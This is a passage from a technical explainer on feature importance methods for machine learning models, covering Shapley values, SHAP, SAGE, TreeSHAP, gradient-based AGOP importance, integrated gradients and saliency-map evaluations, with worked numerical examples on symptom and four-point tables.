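
Players join the game one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in the payoff when they join. The credit depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. If v(S) is the payoff of a group S, then in a game between i and j

value of i = ½ × [v(i) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(i and j) − v(j)]

With M players, the rule considers every group S of the other players:

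value of i = sum over all S of [s! · (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of players in S, and the factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly those players join before i. With three players, the factor is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only one of the other two players, and 1/3 when it contains both.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The values add up to the payoff of the whole group, which is called completeness. Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value. A player who never adds anything gets zero. If a game's payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs of several games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of their values in those games.

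Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to single predictions under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the payoff of a set of inputs is the average prediction for rows that share the patient's values for those inputs. Model B predicts 90 for a patient with both symptoms. The average is 25 for all patients, 45 for those with fever and 50 for those with a cough, so

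fever: ½ × (45 − 25) + ½ × (90 − 50) = 30

cough: ½ × (50 − 25) + ½ × (90 − 45) = 35

The two values add up to 65, the difference between 90 and 25.

An older method for trees, named after Saabas, follows the patient's path and credits each split with the change in the average prediction. In Model B, the split on cough raises the average from 25 to 50 and the split on fever raises it from 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. The method has the same flaw as gain because it uses only the order of the splits. Lundberg and colleagues showed Model A's tree to 34 online participants and asked them to divide the 60-point difference between the average score of 20 and a patient's score of 80. SHAP gives 30 to each symptom, while the Saabas method gives 20 to fever and 40 to cough. They report that SHAP agreed better with the participants' intuition.

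### SAGE and its relation to gain

SAGE applies the same rule to the loss:

v(S) = loss of the average prediction − loss when the model knows only the inputs in S

To find the second loss, the method averages the model's predictions over the possible values of the absent inputs. For squared error and a model that has learned the true relationship, v(S) is the variance of the target that the inputs in S explain. In Model B, fever alone explains 400, cough alone 625 and both together 1,425:

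fever: ½ × 400 + ½ × (1,425 − 625) = 600

cough: ½ × 625 + ½ × (1,425 − 400) = 825

| Model B | Fever | Cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 1,425 |
| Removal with retraining | 800 | 1,025 | 1,825 |
| SAGE | 600 | 825 | 1,425 |

In Model A, each symptom alone explains 400 of the variance and the two together explain 1,200, so each gets 600. Model B's variance is 225 higher, and SAGE assigns all of the increase to cough.

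SAGE is the method most similar to gain, because both divide a reduction in loss completely among the inputs. Gain uses only the order in which the tree split, which gives 625 to cough and then 800 to fever. SAGE averages this with the opposite order, which gives 400 to fever and then 1,025 to cough. When effects add, the order makes no difference. In the four-point table with y = 10a + 4b, SAGE gives 25 to a and 4 to b, the same as gain per row. It also gives 25 and 4 for both of the rescaled networks, even though the sizes of their weights ranked a and b differently, because SAGE uses only their predictions.

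Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, prove that gain is a Shapley value when the forest picks the input for each split at random instead of searching for the best one. The proof also assumes categorical inputs with one branch per category, entropy as the measure of error, and unlimited data and trees. The fever and cough trees show why random choice matters. If half the trees for Model B started with fever and half with cough, the average gains would be 600 for fever and 825 for cough, which are the Shapley values because those also average over both orders. The equality fails when trees choose the best of several candidates. The gains still add up to the total, but two equally informative inputs can get different scores, and an input that becomes more informative can lose credit.

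Unlike gain, SAGE can be calculated on new rows, so an input that makes predictions worse gets a negative score. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* uses this to find faults in data. In three test sets from a bank's marketing campaign, one input was miscoded, such as a call duration in seconds instead of minutes. The model became less accurate, and the faulty input's SAGE score changed visibly. Gain could not be used to find this fault because it is fixed when training ends.

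The same paper tests whether the scores predict how well a model does with only some of the inputs. For each of five datasets, it draws several thousand random subsets of the inputs, trains a new model on each and correlates the model's loss with the subset's total score. The original models included XGBoost, CatBoost and a neural network. SAGE had a correlation of 0.994 on the bank data, against 0.992 for shuffling, but shuffling did very slightly better on the credit data. Leaving out one input at a time did far worse when there were many related inputs, with a correlation of −0.04 for breast cancer genes and −0.45 for images of handwritten digits. These tests are good evidence against leaving out one input at a time, but they show little difference between SAGE and shuffling, and they did not include split gain.

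### Exact for trees, approximate for networks

The number of subsets doubles with every input. Thirteen inputs have 8,192 subsets, and 1,000 genes have more than 10³⁰⁰.

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for trees without going through every subset of the inputs. To predict with an absent input, it follows both branches at every split on that input and averages the results, weighted by the number of training rows in each branch. A leaf depends only on the few inputs along its path, so the algorithm can go through the tree once and record what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf. The SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' SHAP values, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately. The work is proportional to trees × leaves × depth². For a model of the size used by the ATLAS physicists, with 120 trees of up to 16 leaves, four levels and ten inputs, this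 comes to about 31,000 steps, while going through all the subsets would take about two million. With 100 inputs and trees of the same size, TreeSHAP would take the same number of steps, but going through all the subsets would be infeasible.

Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, removed one factor of depth from the running time. They also found that rounding errors could change the order of the top ten inputs in a model with trees only four levels deep. They recommend Banzhaf values, which give every subset equal weight when averaging an input's contribution. In their tests, Banzhaf values ranked inputs almost identically to Shapley values and were faster to compute and less affected by rounding, but they do not add up to the prediction. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, kept Shapley values and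 replaced the algorithm in XGBoost. Their algorithm is more stable than TreeSHAP and ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast on 12 benchmark models.

These shortcuts apply to predictions. Squared error is not a sum over trees, so the SAGE paper relies on sampling even for boosted trees.

Neural networks have no comparable shortcut. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that computing exact SHAP values for neural networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in a reasonable time for large networks, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is NP-hard even in the simplest variant, which replaces absent inputs with fixed reference values. It is also NP-hard for tree ensembles if the analyst wants to explain the predicted class instead of the numerical score that the trees add up to.

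Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks because a layer's average output generally can't be calculated from its average input. If the sum entering a ReLU unit is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the unit's average output is 0.5, but its output for the average sum is zero. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) finds one exception: exact computation is feasible for networks whose weights and signals are all 1 or −1, provided the layers are narrow. Limiting only the number of layers leaves the computation hard.

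Analysts therefore approximate the Shapley values. The simplest method reveals the inputs one by one in random order, fills in the hidden ones with values from other rows, and records how much each input changes the result. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the standard error takes four times as many. SAGE samples rows and orders together, which required 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than computing Shapley values for every row and averaging them.

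KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, uses the fact that Shapley values also solve a regression problem. It evaluates the model on many subsets and fits a weighted sum with one coefficient per input. With M inputs, a subset of size s gets the weight

(M − 1) / [(number of subsets of size s) × s × (M − s)]

For four inputs, the regression weight is 0.25 for each subset of one or three inputs and 0.125 for each subset of two. The fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if the regression covers all subsets, and estimates of them if it covers a sample. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that regression was much more accurate than sampling orders of the inputs for a dense tree with ten inputs.

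*PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of inputs to the regression to capture interactions. It also describes a guarantee by Musco and Witter that, if each subset size is equally likely in the sample, the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. Another approach fits an easily explained model, such as boosted trees, to the evaluations and computes that model's exact Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) warns that such estimates can remain wrong even with unlimited evaluations if the fitted model cannot represent the original.

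Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP avoids sampling by computing SHAP values for small components of the network and passing them backward through the layers. It is fast, but it treats the inputs as independent and replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with linear ones.

### A network that produces its own SHAP values

Some newer networks make the explanation part of the prediction. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, March 2026) introduced ShapPFN, a pretrained network like TabPFN. It outputs a base value and one contribution per input, which add up to the prediction. During training, the software replaces some inputs with values from random rows. An extra loss term penalizes any gap between the resulting average prediction and the sum of the base value and the contributions of the inputs left unchanged. This pushes the contributions toward Shapley values.

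On 14 datasets, the contributions agreed with KernelSHAP's estimates with an R² of 0.963. They took 0.06 seconds on average, against 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. A few slow datasets dominate KernelSHAP's average, since it needed 3.5 seconds for one dataset and over an hour for another. The typical speedup was about 1,400 times. Without the extra term in training, the same architecture reached an R² of only 0.179, so the additive form alone does not produce Shapley values.

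The requirement did not reduce accuracy compared with a network of the same basic design. Both had an average ROC-AUC of 0.848, where 1 is a perfect classifier and 0.5 is guessing. TabPFN version 2 reached 0.872 and a random forest 0.851. The main limit is size. ShapPFN was trained on synthetic tables with two to five inputs, and the comparison with KernelSHAP covered only datasets with few inputs because KernelSHAP became too slow on the others. Still, ShapPFN comes close to producing importance as a by-product, although it is a by-product of each prediction rather than of training.

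### What replaces an absent input

A Shapley value depends on how the analyst fills in the inputs that a subset leaves out. Baseline methods use a fixed reference value. Marginal methods take values from other rows chosen at random, as shuffling does. Conditional methods use only values that are plausible given the inputs in the subset. The marginal and conditional versions agree when the inputs are independent but can differ greatly otherwise.

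The three equivalent formulas for the table with c, the exact copy of a, show the difference.

| SAGE | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, all three formulas | 12.5 | 12.5 | 4 |
| Marginal, 10a + 4b | 25 | 0 | 4 |
| Marginal, 5a + 5c + 4b | 12.5 | 12.5 | 4 |
| Marginal, 30a − 20c + 4b | 75 | −50 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 29, so completeness does not show which version is right. The conditional scores describe the information in the columns, and the marginal scores describe the formula.

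*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can credit inputs that the model ignores, just because they correlate with important ones. It adds that most inputs then score above zero, which makes the list too long for an analyst to manage. The first row of the table shows an ignored input getting credit, since c scores 12.5 even for 10a + 4b. The SAGE paper accepts this effect and notes that it may be desirable in some cases. The paper defines SAGE with conditional distributions, but its software samples from marginal ones because the conditional ones are hard to estimate. The analyst may therefore get scores closer to those in the other three rows.

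Pretrained networks for tables may make the conditional version practical. Regressing the model's predictions on a subset of inputs estimates the average prediction given those inputs, but each subset needs its own regression. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN for these regressions because it needs no retraining. The method can explain any model, including boosted trees. In most of the paper's tests, TabPFN gave the most accurate values, especially for smooth models. For models with jumps, it was slightly less accurate than tree-based estimators but much faster. In a simulation with normally distributed inputs, methods that assumed this distribution did better, but they got notably worse when the distribution changed. Eight inputs require 254 regressions, so the approach still suits only tables with few inputs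 unless the analyst samples subsets.

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates attributions without access to the model. It uses only a table of inputs and the model's predictions, which may be all that an outside auditor of a lender has. As the copied column shows, predictions alone cannot determine a model's marginal SHAP values, so Fonseca and Stoyanovich aim for scores that are "true to the data" rather than "true to the model". Their results were competitive with methods that learn from two to ten rows with known SHAP values.

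Wettenstein and colleagues note that TreeSHAP's usual way of handling absent inputs can also explain equivalent trees differently. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have both fever and cough, 40 have neither, 10 have only fever and 10 have only a cough. Two trees both predict a score of 80 for patients with both symptoms and zero for everyone else, but one splits on fever first and the other on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, TreeSHAP credits 36 to fever and 12 to cough in the first tree, and the reverse in the second. Marginal and conditional SHAP both credit 24 to each symptom in either tree. Although TreeSHAP averages over the orders in which inputs become known, it estimates the missing values from row counts inside the tree, which depend on the order of the splits. XGBoost can avoid the problem by using a set of real background rows, but this takes more computation.

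### Credit for inputs that decide nothing

A group of researchers who explain models with formal logic argue that SHAP values can mislead even when the computation is exact and the inputs are independent. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no inputs, here x and z. If x is 1, the model predicts 1 whatever z is. If x is 0, it predicts 1.5 when z is 1 and −0.5 when z is 0. For a row where both are 1, the prediction is 1, and x alone guarantees it. The average prediction is 0.75 overall, 1 when x is 1, and 1.25 when z is 1, so

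x: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0

z: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

Shapley values can give a score of zero to the input that decides a prediction and all the credit to an irrelevant one. *Explainability is Not a Game* examines every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no inputs and finds at least one kind of misleading score in more than 99% of them. In none of these functions does every deciding input score zero while every irrelevant input gets a nonzero score, but this extreme case does occur in small models with more possible outputs.

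One defense of SHAP is that it explains why the prediction is 0.25 above average, not what would change it. Rows with z = 1 do have higher predictions on average. Learning x first raises the expected prediction by 0.25 and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so the two effects cancel. This explanation is little help to a loan applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, because changing z would do nothing.

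The problem is less serious for global scores. With the model's predictions as the targets, SAGE gives both inputs nonzero scores over the four possible rows, about 0.19 for x and 0.38 for z. A high score for z is reasonable because z changes the prediction by 2 in half the rows.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) blames the choice of payoff rather than Shapley values themselves. The critics propose a payoff based on whether knowing a set of inputs is enough to guarantee the prediction. If the payoff is 1 when it is enough and 0 when it is not, x would get 1 and z would get 0. For numerical predictions, the analyst must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs can take a great deal of computation, which *Explainability is Not a Game* acknowledges as a drawback of the logical approach.

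### Average SHAP values and shares of the loss

People often rank inputs by their average absolute SHAP value, which measures how much an input changes the predictions rather than how much it reduces the loss. In the four-point table, the SHAP values are 5 or −5 for a and 2 or −2 for b, so the averages are 5 and 2. That gives b 29% of the total, compared with 14% under SAGE or gain. The average also counts changes that don't improve the predictions, which may explain why SHAP gave irrelevant inputs up to 32% of the importance in Dunn and colleagues' test.

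SHAP values can still lead to a share of the loss if the analyst has the targets. For each patient in Model B, multiply the SHAP value of fever by the difference between the patient's score and the average, and then average the products over the four groups:

fever: (250 + 450 − 250 + 1,950) / 4 = 600

cough: (375 − 225 + 875 + 2,275) / 4 = 825

These are the SAGE values. The match is exact for squared error when the model predicts perfectly and the SHAP values are conditional. Sun's method for rewriting gain uses the same kind of product. For boosted trees with roughly independent inputs, this makes it possible to approximate SAGE with TreeSHAP using little computation.

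A share of the loss is still not a guide to which inputs to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls selection a separate modeling decision and cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. In a simple counterexample with seven copies of a, conditional SAGE ranks b above each copy, as gain does. An analyst who kept only the top-ranked column would keep b and lose 86% of the variance that the model explains.

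## Reading importance from a neural network's gradients

Shuffling and Shapley values estimate importance only from the outputs of many runs of a network. But a network's output also has an exact slope with respect to each input at every row, and Friedman defines influence in terms of these slopes. On this view, split gain substitutes for a quantity that can be computed directly for a network.

For each row, the software computes the slope of the prediction with respect to every input, using the same backward calculation that training uses for the weights. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is a square table with one row and one column per input:

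AGOP entry for x and z = average over the data of (∂F/∂x) × (∂F/∂z)

On the diagonal x and z are the same input, so the entry is the average squared slope. Multiplying it by the variance of x gives Friedman's quantity:

AGOP entry for x and x × variance of x = (Friedman's influence of x)²

If the analyst has already scaled every column to a variance of 1, as is common for networks, the diagonal needs no correction. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, calls the diagonal entry an input's "importance". An input that never affects the prediction has a slope of zero in every row of the data, so its row and column in the table are all zeros.

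The method needs little computation because one backward pass per row gives the slopes for all inputs, whether there are 13 or 1,000. Shuffling needs a separate forward pass for each input.

### Slopes in the two examples

An earlier section gave a network that fits the four-point table with y = 10a + 4b:

prediction = 4 × ReLU(3a + 2b) − 2 × ReLU(a + 2b)

Where both units are active, the network's slope is 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10 for a and 4 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 4 for b. The diagonal entries of the AGOP are 100 and 16, and multiplying them by the variance of 0.25 gives 25 and 4, the same as the gain per row. Rescaling a unit leaves these scores unchanged because the network still computes the same function.

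The scores depend on the slope that the software uses at the corner of a ReLU. In the row where a and b are both 0, each unit is at that corner, and most software uses a slope of zero there. The computed scores are then 18.75 and 3, but the shares are still 86% and 14%.

For fever (f) and cough (c), a smooth network could represent Model B as 80fc + 10c. The slope for cough is 10 without fever and 90 with it, and the slope for fever is 0 without a cough and 80 with it:

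cough: (10² + 90²)/2 × 0.25 = 1,025

fever: (0² + 80²)/2 × 0.25 = 800

These are the scores from removal with retraining, and they count the combined effect twice in the same way.

But the formula 80fc + 10c is only one way to fit the data. Fever and cough are always 0 or 1, and the slope depends on how the network behaves between those values, where there are no patients. All four formulas below make the same predictions for every possible patient:

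| Formula | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| 80fc + 10c | 800 | 1,025 |
| 80 × ReLU(f + c − 1) + 10c | 400 | 525 |
| 80fc² + 10c² | 800 | 2,050 |
| 80·s(f)·s(c) + 10·s(c), where s(z) = 3z² − 2z³ | 0 | 0 |

The function s rises from 0 to 1 but is flat at both ends, so every slope in the last row is zero. For yes-or-no inputs, the prediction at 1 minus the prediction at 0 is a safer measure than the slope. It gives 800 and 1,025 for all four formulas but requires two extra predictions per input and row.

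Continuous inputs such as age leave less room for this, because the data cover the range, but their gradients can still mislead. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives an example of a function that adds a tiny, rapid ripple in x₁ to a plain dependence on x₂. With a ripple of height 0.1 and both inputs spread evenly between −π and π, x₁ explains about 0.15% of the variance. Yet its average squared slope is 50 times that of x₂, because the ripple is steep.

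Gradients also inherit shuffling's trouble with correlated inputs. In the table with a column c that copies a, the formula 30a − 20c + 4b gives a score of 225 to a and 100 to c, although the two columns together account for only 25. Here the rest of the AGOP helps. Its entry for a and c is 30 × (−20) = −600, and adding twice this entry times the covariance of 0.25 gives the score of the pair:

225 + 100 − 2 × 600 × 0.25 = 25

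The pair scores 25 under all three equivalent formulas from that example. The calculation is exact only for weighted sums, but it shows that using only the diagonal discards useful information. The same correction would apply to the columns that encode chest pain.

Unlike gain, gradient importance is calculated without the targets. It measures how much the network's output responds to each input, so it can give a high rank to a record number the network has memorized, even on new rows.

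### Do the weights line up with the gradients?

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, argue that training encodes the AGOP in a network's weights. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, with one row per unit. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of one input's squared first-layer weights, the score that is meaningless because units can be rescaled. They propose that WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP in a trained network. Later versions allow a power of the AGOP. They call this claim the Neural Feature Ansatz, where an ansatz is an educated guess to be checked.

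Many networks compute the same function, and the ansatz concerns which of them training finds, so it doesn't contradict the rescaling argument. The similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP, where 1 means exactly proportional, is 0.89 for the network above and 0.76 for its rescaled version. It is 1 for a network with a single unit, ReLU(10a + 4b), whose squared weights, 100 and 16, equal the tree's gains.

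Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations between 0.970 and 0.998 in the first layer for four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tables, where the median correlation was above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the starting values before comparing, and both choices favor a high correlation.

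Part of the match is automatic because the gradient with respect to the inputs passes through the first layer. The AGOP therefore equals WᵀKW, where K holds the average products of the slopes at the units. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) trained a network whose correlation reached 0.93. When they replaced K with a random matrix of the same overall scale and spread, the correlation was still 0.53. Training accounts for the rest, because each update changes the weights along the directions in which the units' slopes are large. The starting weights dilute this effect, so the match is weaker early in training and in networks that start with large weights.

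Proofs exist for simple networks. Tansley and colleagues studied networks without ReLU or any other nonlinear step. If such a network has L layers, starts with matching scales in neighboring layers and trains in very small steps, then

WᵀW = AGOP^(1/L)

With a penalty on large weights, the equation also holds in the long run for other starting weights. Because of the exponent, the first-layer weights of a deep network understate differences between inputs. For example, if a network has two outputs, 10a and 4b, its AGOP has 100 and 16 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With five layers, the squared first-layer weights of a and b would be about 2.5 and 1.7, so the share of input a would be 59%, compared with 86% in the AGOP.

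*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for ReLU networks close to the four-point example. The target is a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, and the network has one hidden layer of at least four units, without constants. Infinitely many weight settings fit such a target perfectly, including many whose units point in unrelated directions. But gradient descent from very small starting weights turns every unit toward the target's direction or its exact opposite. For the target 10a + 4b, each unit's weights would approach a ratio of 10 to 4, and input a would account for 86% of the sum of their squares.

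This doesn't extend to nonlinear networks in general. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) needs one unit for each input, so WᵀW has zeros off the diagonal. The AGOP has nonzero entries there because both slopes are positive in a quarter of the rows, and Tansley and colleagues show that no power of it is proportional to WᵀW. Both measures still give the two inputs equal importance, so the ranking is the same in this example.

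Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the ansatz with an equation that holds exactly once training with a penalty λ on large weights has settled. For the first layer, its diagonal says

sum of squared weights of x = −(1/λ) × average over rows of (∂loss/∂x) × x

The right-hand side measures how fast the training loss would fall if the whole column x were scaled up slightly. Squared weights therefore contain information about the loss, unlike slopes of the prediction, but they describe only the end of training, not the total reduction in loss.

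They also built a case in which the two measures diverge. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 rows are identical, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = 0. The AGOP concentrates on x₁ and x₂, while the trained weights concentrate on x₃ and x₄. The similarity between the AGOP and the weights was below 0.068, against 0.994 for the new equation. The weights are the better guide here, since x₃x₄ accounts for more than 99.9% of the target's variance. Friedman's squared influence, computed from the true formula, is nearly ten times as high for x₁ as for x₃. It averages the slope and the variance separately, so it doesn't reflect that the target's slope in x₃ is nonzero in just the rare rows where x₃ varies. Such data are extreme, but the same problem would arise on a smaller scale with a rare and decisive blood marker.

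Two 2026 papers also suggest that the alignment is partial. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports ReLU networks in which 83% to 90% of the AGOP's total lay on the directions that determined the target, compared with only 29% to 50% for the first-layer weights. The tests covered simple proportionality, not the versions with a power. In *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Nyström (2026) studies the weaker condition that the two matrices share the same main directions, and concludes that even this depends on the layer and the scale of the weights, so training doesn't always produce it.

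An analyst who wants gradient importance has no need of the ansatz, since computing the slopes directly takes a single pass through the data.

### Models that use the AGOP to train

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method. A kernel machine predicts for a new patient from the training patients, giving more influence to similar ones. In its standard form it treats all inputs alike when it measures similarity, so irrelevant columns make truly similar patients look different. A recursive feature machine corrects this by repeating two steps:

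1. Fit the kernel machine and compute its AGOP.
2. Multiply the inputs by a power of the AGOP, commonly the square root or the fourth root, and fit again.

If the AGOP were diagonal, with entries of 100 for a and 16 for b, its square root would multiply a by 10 and b by 4, so a difference in a would count 2.5 times as much as an equal difference in b. An input with no effect on the output would be multiplied by 0.

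This comes closer to gain importance than any measure computed after training, because the model needs the scores to train, just as a tree needs the gains to choose its splits. The scores also improved predictions in tests by Boix-Adsera and colleagues on 120 small tables, where the method averaged 85.10% accuracy, against 83.71% for the same kernel without the AGOP. However, Pasternak found that the method fell well behind neural networks on arithmetic problems with noisy or unbalanced training data, though changing the training labels closed much of the gap.

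The original method becomes too slow beyond roughly 70,000 rows. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a tree. It fits a quick model to a sample of the rows, finds the combination of inputs along which the model's predictions vary most, and splits the rows at the median of that combination. It repeats this within each group until none has more than a set number of rows, typically 60,000, and then trains a separate recursive feature machine in each group. It also tries versions that use only the AGOP's diagonal, which suits tables because each column has its own meaning.

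They compared xRFM with boosted trees, ordinary networks and, on the first two benchmarks, the pretrained network TabPFN-v2:

| Benchmark | Datasets | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALENT | 300 | best of 32 methods | third |
| TabArena-Lite | 51 | among the top three | competitive |
| Large tables from meta-test | 17 | best | second |

In *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), xRFM scores close to tuned boosted trees on TabArena's regression datasets and well below the newer pretrained networks. An analyst can therefore switch from boosted trees to xRFM without losing much accuracy or giving up a built-in feature ranking.

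There is little evidence that xRFM's ranking is right. For house prices in California, it ranked longitude first, which is plausible because the coast lies to the west. For breast cancer, its top input was the average number of concave points in the outline of the cells, a known sign of malignancy. But plausible top inputs are a weak test of a ranking, and Beaglehole and colleagues leave a comparison with Shapley values and tree importance to future work.

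The tree also complicates the ranking. In one of their simulations, a variable x₀ decides which of two sets of three inputs affects the target. The tree splits on x₀, and each group's model then finds its own three inputs, which a single global ranking would mix together. But x₀ barely affects the predictions within a group, and gradients don't capture the jump between groups, just as in an ordinary tree. The AGOPs of the final groups alone would therefore not show that x₀ matters.

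### Slopes for a single prediction

The same slopes can explain one patient's prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the absolute slope of an image classifier's score with respect to each pixel and displayed the result as a picture called a saliency map. For one row of a table, the map is one number per column.

A slope describes what a small change would do, which is not the same as what an input has contributed. Suppose a prediction rises from 0 to 10 as a blood marker x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 10:

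prediction = 10 × (1 − ReLU(1 − x))

For a patient with x = 2, the slope is zero, so the marker's saliency is zero even though it is the only input and explains the entire prediction. Predicted probabilities also flatten near 0 and 1. The slope of a predicted probability p is proportional to p × (1 − p), so it is about 250 times smaller at 99.9% than at 50%. The patients about whom the network is most certain therefore contribute almost nothing to the AGOP of a classifier's probabilities. Taking slopes of the log odds avoids this.

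Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The analyst chooses a reference row, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line from it to the patient's row, averaging the slopes on the way:

score of x = (x − baseline x) × average of ∂F/∂x along the line

For the blood marker with a baseline of 0, the slope is 10 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is 5 × 2 = 10. The scores of all inputs add up to the prediction minus the baseline's prediction, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change. The software approximates the average with 20 to 300 points on the line.

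Completeness doesn't settle how to divide a joint effect. For a patient with both symptoms in Model B and a baseline without symptoms, integrated gradients give 40 to fever and 50 to cough when the formula is 80fc + 10c. The ReLU formula and the formula that is flat at both ends get the same scores, although their plain slopes gave scores as different as 400 and 0. But 80fc² + 10c² gets 26.7 for fever and 63.3 for cough. Integrated gradients avoid the problem of flat regions but still depend on behavior that no data constrain, and impossibility theorems limit what any complete score can reveal about a model.

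The baseline also matters. A black image may be a reasonable baseline for a photograph, but in patient data a row of zeros describes a patient aged 0 with no cholesterol. The average patient is a more natural choice, and some methods average the results over many baselines drawn from the training rows.

### From local scores to a global ranking

With the baseline at a = b = 0.5, integrated gradients in the four-point table equal the SHAP values, so averaging their absolute values again gives b 29% of the total. Averaging their squares gives 25 for a and 4 for b, which matches Friedman's squared influence and gain per row.

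For Model B with the formula 80fc + 10c and a baseline of 0.5 for both symptoms, integrated gradients also equal the SHAP values. Combining them with the patients' scores, as in the previous section, therefore gives the SAGE values:

| Model B | Fever | Cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared slope × variance | 800 | 1,025 | 1,825 |
| Integrated gradients × target | 600 | 825 | 1,425 |
| Gain | 800 | 625 | 1,425 |

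Getting a complete score in units of loss from a network this way takes fairly little computation. The match with SAGE depends on independent symptoms, a perfect model and a formula that is linear in each input, so the result for a real network is an approximation.

### Tests of gradient maps

Almost all tests of these methods used images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working backward, and compared the maps with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. The maps from plain gradients changed as they should. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals backward and produces sharper pictures, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. They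 resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, because multiplying by the input keeps the object's outline visible whatever the network does.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) tested how accurately such methods rank pixels by importance. The researchers blanked out the pixels that a method ranked highest, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods did clearly better, one averaging the squared gradients over many noisy copies of an image and the other taking their variance. The images were so redundant that a network trained with a random 90% of the pixels removed could still classify more than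 60% of a large test set correctly.

Later evaluations weakened both conclusions. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the first test confounds the method with the task. If the object always fills the center of the image, a reasonable map for a trained network and one for a random network can look alike. On tasks built to avoid this, some of the earlier failures disappeared. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports a flaw in the second test. The shape of the blanked-out region can itself reveal the class, so the new network may learn from that shape. Filling these regions less conspicuously made different versions of the test agree much better on which methods were best.

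Both checks are easier on tables, because the columns are few and have fixed meanings. An analyst can retrain the network on shuffled targets and see whether the gradient ranking changes. If it doesn't, the ranking reflects the inputs' distribution or the network's design rather than anything the network learned about the disease. The analyst can also drop the top-ranked columns and retrain to test whether the ranking is useful. Because those columns are missing from every row, the new network can't learn from differences in which values were removed for each patient.

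## Importance from a network's training history or structure

Gain is recorded during training, and a reader can follow the structure of the finished tree from one question to the next. Shuffling, Shapley values and gradients use neither the training record nor the structure. Some researchers have tried to keep a similar record of the loss for networks, and others have rewritten a trained network as a tree.

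### Dividing the fall in loss among the weights

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, keep the record for individual weights and call the method loss change allocation. If one weight moves slightly, the loss changes by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight times the distance moved. A training step moves every weight at once, and for a small step the separate changes add up:

change in loss ≈ sum over all weights of (slope × movement)

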